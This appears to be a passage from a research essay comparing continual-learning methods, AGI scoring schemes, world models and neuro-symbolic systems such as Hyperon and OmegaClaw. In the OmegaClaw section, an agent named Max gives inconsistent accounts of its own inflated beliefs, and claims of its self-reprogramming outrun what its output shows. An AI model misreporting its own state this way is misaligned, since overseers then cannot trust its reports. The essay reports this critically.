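So most of the improvement came without any change to the model. However, the records also led the model to look things up less often, which saved time but meant it skipped checks that the current task needed. Reinforcement learning restored some of this checking.

Parameter updates would be more useful if they caused less forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy gets a question and an expert's answer, while the student copy gets only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded 42 per cent of the time without the expert's answer and 100 per cent with it, so the student had much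 to learn from the teacher.

With this method, a model learned three skills one after another and kept all three. Ordinary training on the experts' answers made it lose each skill when it started the next. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the model's own answers, which changes its existing behavior less. But the method needs an expert's answer to learn from, so for an original discovery the system would have to find the answer first, perhaps with a checker's help.

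*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on another small model. Only a modified form of self-distillation left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects after it had learned them in sequence. This method was less good at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning did this best, though it was sensitive to unreliable rewards.

One of the worst cases of forgetting in that comparison occurred without any change to the model's parameters. A method called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. It raised performance on finance questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of this gain disappeared when GEPA rewrote the instructions for biology. Forgetting can therefore affect memory outside the model too, but it is much easier to fix there because a system can save the old instructions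 in a separate file.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests longer and more realistic work. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments from the same job, and an agent must pass each assignment before starting the next. The agents could keep notes and reusable skills, but their parameters stayed frozen. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3 per cent of the tasks, even though it received feedback and a second attempt when it failed an assignment.

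These scores do not separate learning from general ability. If an agent passed each assignment it reached with the same probability $q$, it would complete a task with probability $q^5$. A completion rate of 23.3 per cent would require a $q$ of about 75 per cent, and the agent would pass about 45 per cent of all assignments. This is close to the actual result, so the scores could be much the same if experience made no difference.

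### Working, episodic and procedural memory

In 2023 Goertzel compared language models with the Standard Model of the Mind, a framework that AI researchers and cognitive scientists built from research on human thinking. It divides the mind into parts with different functions, including several kinds of memory. The table compares his assessment with what agents have now.

| Memory | What it holds in people | Goertzel on the models of 2023 | Agents in 2026 |
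|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Whatever a person is thinking about | Strong for language only | Long contexts, still mainly for text |
| Episodic | Events in the person's life | No lifelong record | Searchable logs and saved conversations |
| Procedural | How to do things | Could describe steps, but understood little of their effects | Saved instructions and programs |

A log is only part of an episodic memory. Goertzel pointed out that people index events by time, place and relationship to themselves and others. A dated log records the time, but the agent still has to work out which of several thousand entries is relevant now. For creative work, the most valuable entries may be the failed attempts, which mathematicians seldom publish.

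Procedural memory is harder to replace. In the Standard Model, people learn continually as a side effect of acting, and practice combines several steps into one. An agent that relies on a file of instructions has to reread them every time. A saved program comes closer to a practised skill, since it runs many steps without the model reasoning through each one. But nobody can write a program for what Gowers calls a "nose" for promising approaches. People acquire that judgement through practice, and a model would probably need its parameters changed to do the same.

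### Scores in "A Definition of AGI"

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure all the main human abilities together. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities based on a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
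|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports GPT-5's working memory scores as 100 per cent for text, 25 per cent for vision and zero for sound. Both models lose points for retrieval because they state false things confidently.

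By August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any later model to the project's website, so these totals are weak evidence about current systems. The zero for storing memories depends on what counts as storing them. The test includes questions such as what the user and a colleague discussed yesterday, which an agent with saved conversations can often answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and search tools "capability contortions" that hide the missing ability. They argue that these are expensive and do not scale to work that takes weeks, and suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters.

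This objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure the model alone. But a hybrid includes its modules by definition, so its score should count whatever it can reliably remember with them. Results from Asawa and colleagues suggest this score would be above zero but well below the maximum.

There is also disagreement about how much a missing ability should matter. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent at all. Under equal weighting, it loses only 10 points. A different kind of average penalises such gaps:

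$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to the weakest abilities, and as $p$ approaches zero, a single score of zero brings the result to zero. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines the results for a range of values of $p$ and gives GPT-5 only about 24 per cent. Goertzel's human-capable standard is even stricter.

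In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) judged that only continual learning needed a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering could close the other gaps. Khoja, who worked on the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that a public model would score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028.

The ten abilities do not include creativity. The closest measure is part of the retrieval score, which includes tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible. A system could therefore score 100 per cent without forming an important new concept, so Goertzel's objection could still apply to it.

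### Models of the physical world

Children learn that cups fall and balls roll long before they can read, and people rarely write such things down. LeCun bases his case for learned world models on this. A system that plans actions in the physical world has to predict their consequences, and he thinks it must learn to do so mainly by observing the world, not by reading about it.

Goertzel made a related criticism in 2023. He thought language models handled a procedure by breaking it into parts and finding similar parts in their training text, without representing what each step would do to the world. This can work for a familiar recipe but not when an unusual step changes everything after it.

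Tests from 2025 gave LeCun some support. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether a system can judge if the events in a video are physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did only slightly better than chance. On SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, models had already closed part of the gap with people. GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent on a subset of the questions and GPT-5 scored 70.8, compared with 88.9 for people.

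A model can fail such tests because it misreads the images, even if it would understand an accurate description of them. On a visual IQ test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text. The planetary orbits experiment avoids this problem because the transformer received the planets' positions directly, but it provides less evidence about models trained on physics texts.

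GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence on the other side. For one maze game, it wrote programs that amounted to a world model in code, which an interpreter ran. A module can therefore supply part of what LeCun wants when the rules are simple enough to write down, but folding a shirt is much harder to capture in code than a maze.

Abstract creative work doesn't always depend on knowledge of the physical world. The mathematical results of 2026 needed no such knowledge, although Zahavy may be right that Einstein's thought experiment needed it. Poor physical understanding would limit a hybrid more in engineering or laboratory science than in number theory, and would by itself keep the hybrid below the human-capable standard.

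### Goals that grow out of a life

Goertzel thinks goals partly explain the lack of creativity. He writes that people's goals emerge from their mental development and surroundings, and change as they grow. People also accept goals from others because those goals fit in with the rest of their lives, and this affects how they pursue them. He considers this especially important in art and science. He thinks ChatGPT and AutoGPT cannot see their goals this way, and connects this to "their failure as artists and innovators".

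AutoGPT was an early agent that took a user's goal and had GPT-4 plan the steps and then carry them out. Later agents can do far more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimates that they are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

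This is progress in pursuing goals rather than choosing them. METR's tasks are largely in software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks that people set in advance and that have checkable answers. A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can remember something, since a model may finish work that takes a person 27 hours in much less time.

*Continual Learning Exam* makes a similar distinction in its five levels of learning ability. At the fourth level, an agent designs its own investigation of a problem that someone else supplies. At the fifth, it also chooses the problems and revises its research plans as its findings accumulate. OpenAI's model did much of what the fourth level requires when it solved its assigned problems in October, though an agent at that level must also reuse its findings in later investigations. Claude's unplanned result on the zeta function in August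 came nearest to the fifth level, but it was still closely related to the assigned subject.

A module that gives an agent its own projects would be easy to build. It could keep a list of open questions, choose one each morning and add new ones as it worked. Choosing well is harder, and again depends on research taste. Goertzel accepted that someone could build a more human-like system of goals around a language model, but expected this to turn quickly into a broader design with the model as one component. Such a design might no longer count as the kind of hybrid he was criticising.

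The link between self-chosen goals and creativity is weaker than Goertzel suggests. Bach wrote many of his cantatas for weekly church services, so original work can begin with someone else's request. A person's career and favourite subjects can also limit which problems they try, whereas OpenAI's model had neither to keep it away from Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Self-chosen goals matter more for starting a new field, because its problems can't be assigned before someone has thought of them. In a team like Alpöge and Claude, the person can still provide the direction.

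### Whether notes can carry discoveries forward

The most serious argument for lasting memory is that creative work builds on earlier work, as linear algebra did over two centuries. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* attributes nearly all human intellectual feats to the ability to gather knowledge over time. If a system loses each new concept at the end of a session, it can never use one concept to form the next.

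Notes, code and proof libraries can give models a lasting memory. Humanity also has to store its knowledge outside people's minds, since mathematicians die and the next generation learns from books. Lean's library, Mathlib, lets anyone use a theorem without proving it again. Models can also build on new results, as OpenAI's did in its solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions.

But a frozen model isn't changed by what it reads, as a student is, so it has to find the right note each time and recognise that it is relevant. Suppose the model had invented $\sqrt{-1}$ while working on cubic equations and filed the idea under that heading. A search for similar text would find the note when another cubic equation came up, but might miss it in a problem about alternating current. A concept's most valuable uses may be the ones that its first description helps least to find. An engineer who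 has used complex numbers for years doesn't need to search for them.

Developers can get around this by training the next model on the discoveries of the last one. This takes months, whereas a person can absorb a new concept overnight. But every copy of the new model then has the concept, while people have to teach it to one another individually. Training a new model doesn't help with private work that never enters the training text, or with an idea that an agent needs next week.

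There is good evidence that outside records let hybrids build one theorem on another. Nobody has shown that these records are enough for building one concept on another, because benchmarks of continual learning mostly test practical knowledge, such as how a database stores its prices. A better experiment would have a hybrid develop a new area of mathematics for several weeks, then test three versions of it on new problems: one with its notes, one without them, and one with its parameters trained on them. If the trained version recognised uses for the new concepts that the version with notes missed, critics would have good evidence that outside memory is not enough.

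## Systems in which the language model is not the centre

Critics who doubt that notes and tools are enough often propose moving the language model out of the centre. In their designs, other components store the system's knowledge and choose its next action, calling the language model when it can help. Goertzel's version is OpenCog Hyperon, an open-source project that combines several kinds of AI. It is a nearly complete rewrite of OpenCog, which his team began to release in 2008 and later found hard to use and too slow at large scale.

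### How Hyperon answers a question

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a shared store of knowledge, the Atomspace, which is a graph. Each link can join any number of items, rather than the usual two, and those items can include other links. This lets the system record a statement about another statement, such as "Alice doubts that Fritz is a frog". The Atomspace also holds programs, written in a new language called MeTTa, that search the graph for patterns and add, remove or replace parts of it, including their own code.

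One example has four entries:

- Fritz croaks.
- Fritz eats flies.
- Anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog.
- Any frog is green.

Suppose a user asks for something green. The MeTTa interpreter works backwards:

1. It looks for an entry about what makes $x$ green, and finds that $x$ must be a frog.
2. It looks up "frog", and finds that $x$ must croak and eat flies.
3. It searches for something that croaks. The entry about Fritz fits, so $x$ becomes Fritz.
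4. It confirms that Fritz eats flies, and returns "Fritz".

If the user asks whether Sam is green, and the Atomspace contains nothing about Sam, the interpreter returns the conditions it couldn't settle instead of answering "no": that Sam croaks and that Sam eats flies. In Goertzel's design, the system could then translate these conditions into English and put them to a language model. Alexey Potapov, who helped create MeTTa, compares language models in this role to reflexes or instincts under the control of a reasoning engine.

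A language model's answer may be wrong, so Hyperon also needs logic that can handle uncertainty. Suppose 90 per cent of animals that croak are frogs, 70 per cent of frogs are green, and 10 per cent of other animals are green. If croaking gives no further information about colour once we know whether an animal is a frog, the chance that a croaking animal is green is

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.64$$

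Hyperon can also use evolutionary program learning, which improves programs much as AlphaEvolve does. A rule in the Atomspace is a program, so the system could try different definitions of a frog, such as something that croaks and lives near water. It could then reason logically with whichever definition worked best.

### How a shared graph might produce new concepts

Goertzel argued in 2023 that connecting a language model to Wolfram Alpha does not merge their separate ways of representing knowledge. In Hyperon, all the methods read and write the same graph. When one method gets stuck, the system is supposed to restate the problem in a form that suits another. Goertzel also plans to include conceptual blending, the process that Fauconnier used to explain complex numbers. Hyperon could in principle match the relations in multiplication with those in rotation and add the blend to the graph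 as a new item. The logic could then prove theorems about it, and the program learner could use it in programs.

Hyperon's shared graph differs from many attached modules, such as satisfiability solvers, which don't produce new concepts for later use. But a language model can also write a new definition in Lean, and later proofs can use it. The shared graph would make new concepts easier to reuse, but it would not by itself show which ones are worth creating. The system would still have far too many combinations to try. Hyperon uses a mechanism that directs attention to a small part of the graph, but nobody has shown that this mechanism finds the valuable combinations.

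### What Hyperon and OmegaClaw have shown

OmegaClaw, released in 2026, is an agent framework built on Hyperon. Its core is about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to the project's documentation, the ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*. OmegaClaw runs in a continuous loop, manages its own goals and uses Anthropic's Claude as its default language model.

In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes discussing a mathematical paper on honesty with one of these agents, Max Botnick. Goertzel had produced the paper with several language models. Max objected that it assumed an agent could detect contradictions between its own beliefs. Max cited an earlier session in which it noticed that some of its beliefs about itself were inflated only after a colleague challenged them. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about scheduled checks.

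The objection was good, but the story is weak evidence for Hyperon. In Max's first account, the colleague's challenge exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, but a later account gave the number as two. Goertzel wrote in his headline that Max had reprogrammed itself, but according to Max's output a few days afterwards, its new checks were not yet running in its main loop. Goertzel also didn't give the same paper to the same language model without the Hyperon parts, so we can't tell whether those parts contributed to the objection.

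Max provides even less evidence about creativity because, as Goertzel notes, it does not yet have "creative concept creation". He describes Max as ordinary language models with a thin layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning. By his 2023 definition, that looks more like a model-centred hybrid than an alternative to one.

Neither Hyperon nor OmegaClaw has a known score on a public test of general intelligence, though even AlexNot, the small program search without a neural network, has such a score. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (summer 2026), Goertzel admitted that his team did not yet have its own set of tests either. Hyperon therefore remains a proposal for how to get abstract creativity, with no public evidence that it works.

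### Other ways to combine networks and symbols

Belle and Marcus make a case for neuro-symbolic AI that doesn't depend on any one design. They argue that neural networks need too much data, have trouble using expert knowledge and can't guarantee that their output will obey a rule, and that explicit symbols can help with all three problems. They consider neuro-symbolic methods probably necessary for progress, but not sufficient. Their main reason for thinking them necessary is that reliable answers about the world require a model of it. They also admit that a network trained to respect a rule may still break it.

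d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, proposes a cycle: "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". A network trains on some data, and an extraction program turns part of what it has learned into explicit rules. The system reasons with these rules and corrects them, then builds them back into a smaller network and continues training.

His example is a network that learns from pictures which of two towers is taller, and another that learns which of two handwritten digits is larger. Both relations follow the same rule:

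$$\text{if } X > Y \text{ and } Y > Z, \text{ then } X > Z$$

A system that extracts this rule from the towers can reuse it for the digits, and can apply it to any number of objects without the errors that build up in a long chain of thought. This would be an abstraction, since the rule keeps the structure that the two problems share and leaves out the blocks and digits. But exact reasoning can't correct a bad rule. If a system extracted the same rule from a few football results, it would conclude that whenever team A has beaten team B and team B has beaten team C, A is certain to beat C.

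d’Avila Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck, and says that extracting knowledge from a network as large as a language model is daunting, "if not impossible". He therefore suggests working on small parts of a network during training. That makes his proposal a different way to build AI, not something developers could simply add to Claude or GPT-6.

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his student Edward Hu proposed a design in 2023 that falls between these positions. As Goertzel describes it, a language model supplies many specific patterns, and a second component looks for short descriptions that summarise them. A third component learns by trial and error how the other two should interact with the outside world. Goertzel thought this could lead to deeper creativity because the system could blend actual abstractions, but he warned that learning short descriptions at scale had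 so far proved mostly intractable.

In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu separate a compact model of the world from a large network that answers questions. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but playing well takes a very large network. The world model can generate unlimited practice questions for the network, so the network can be huge without memorising a limited set of examples. They do not describe extracting abstractions from an existing language model, and their world model could itself be a neural network.

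Their emphasis on short descriptions does suggest a way to choose concepts. Suppose a definition takes $d$ bits to store, and each use replaces a description of $\ell$ bits with a name of $s$ bits. After $k$ uses, the concept has saved space if

$$k(\ell - s) > d$$

If $d$ is 60, $\ell$ is 40 and $s$ is 10, the concept gives a net saving from the third use. This rule favours concepts that apply in many places, which people value in an abstraction, but it can include only the uses that the system has already found. Bombelli had one use for $\sqrt{-1}$, so under this rule he might have been right to discard it.

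### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection to designs like Hyperon comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that seventy years of research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (quoted in Cook, *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI*). Researchers who build in their own knowledge do well for a while, until a simpler method with more computing power overtakes them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives an example from the 1970s, when researchers turned doctors' advice on spotting bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any expertise that the doctors could not put into words.

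Goertzel wants Hyperon to learn most of what it knows, and has thought since he was young that writing out all of a mind's knowledge by hand would be absurd. But people still decide which learning methods Hyperon has and how they fit together, and a large network might learn a better arrangement. Some evidence in this direction comes from the Mathematical Olympiad, where language models without formal modules did better than AlphaProof had a year earlier.

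Sutton's lesson is not an argument against symbols, because symbolic methods can also improve with more computing power. AlphaProof's search through Lean proofs does, and so can a program that builds a huge graph of rules from data.

Goertzel told Shapira that he accepts a weak form of the lesson, that intelligence needs scale, but rejects the strong form, that scale is enough. His evidence was the leaked source code of Claude Code, which contained about 600,000 lines of what he called "neural-symbolic hackery" in addition to the language model. This shows that Anthropic thought a lot of conventional software was worth writing, but not how much of that software does any reasoning or whether the next model will still need it.

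### Dividing the credit

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling. He points to one file in the Claude Code leak that has 3,167 lines and 486 branch points. He also counts AlphaEvolve, AlphaProof and code interpreters as successes for neuro-symbolic AI.

The label "neuro-symbolic" can become too broad to mean much. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus says that all the world's software relies on symbol manipulation. If any software counts, every chatbot is neuro-symbolic, including those he criticised. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. d'Avila Garcez uses a narrower definition, which includes an agent that writes and runs programs but doesn't include a network merely because it is written in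 Python or uses symbols as input and output.

Counting lines of code can't show what made a system succeed. A better method is to change the model and the module separately. The travel-planning experiment by Gundawar and colleagues happens to provide all four combinations:

| Trips planned successfully | Without checkers | With checkers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |

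The better model alone adds 4.4 points, and the checkers alone add 5. Together they add 20.6, so the part that depends on having both is

$$20.6 - 4.4 - 5 = 11.2$$

More than half of the success therefore belongs to the combination, and neither camp can claim it. (Repeated attempts also account for some of it.)

On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the choice of language model matters a great deal. ARC Prize lists scores from 0.17 to 100 per cent for models tested in October and November 2026, and differences in setup explain only part of this range. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra wrote out the games' mechanics as logical rules. This supports the view that explicit symbols are useful, but the language model produced them itself.

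### Tests that remove or replace a part

OmegaClaw would be a good subject for such experiments, because its language model and its symbolic memory are separate. Each comparison would have to use the same problems, computing budget and number of attempts.

| Change | Result that would favour Hyperon |
|---|---|
| Replace the Atomspace with plain text notes | Performance falls, especially on unfamiliar problems |
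| Replace Claude with a weaker model | Performance falls less than it does for an ordinary agent |
| Turn off concept creation, once it exists | The system finds fewer ideas that help with later problems |
| Give an ordinary agent the whole Atomspace as a tool | Hyperon still does better |

The last comparison is the most relevant to Goertzel's claim. If an ordinary agent did just as well using the Atomspace as a tool, the symbolic parts would be valuable, but the language model could stay at the centre.

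Goertzel has proposed similar experiments, including one that replaces one part of a system with a perfect version. If an agent gets lost in a maze, researchers can give it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, its own map was the problem. If it still gets lost, the problem is probably its planning. Researchers could test creativity the same way by giving a system the key concept for an unsolved problem. If the system then solved the problem, it had been missing the concept rather than the ability to reason with it.

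He also expects that some abilities may appear only when many parts work together, perhaps all 20. Testing every combination of 20 parts would take more than a million ($2^{20}$) versions of the system. Goertzel replies that a good part should improve at least some measures as soon as it is added. That makes his approach testable, but with enough measures, at least one will usually improve by chance, so his team would need to name the measures before each test.
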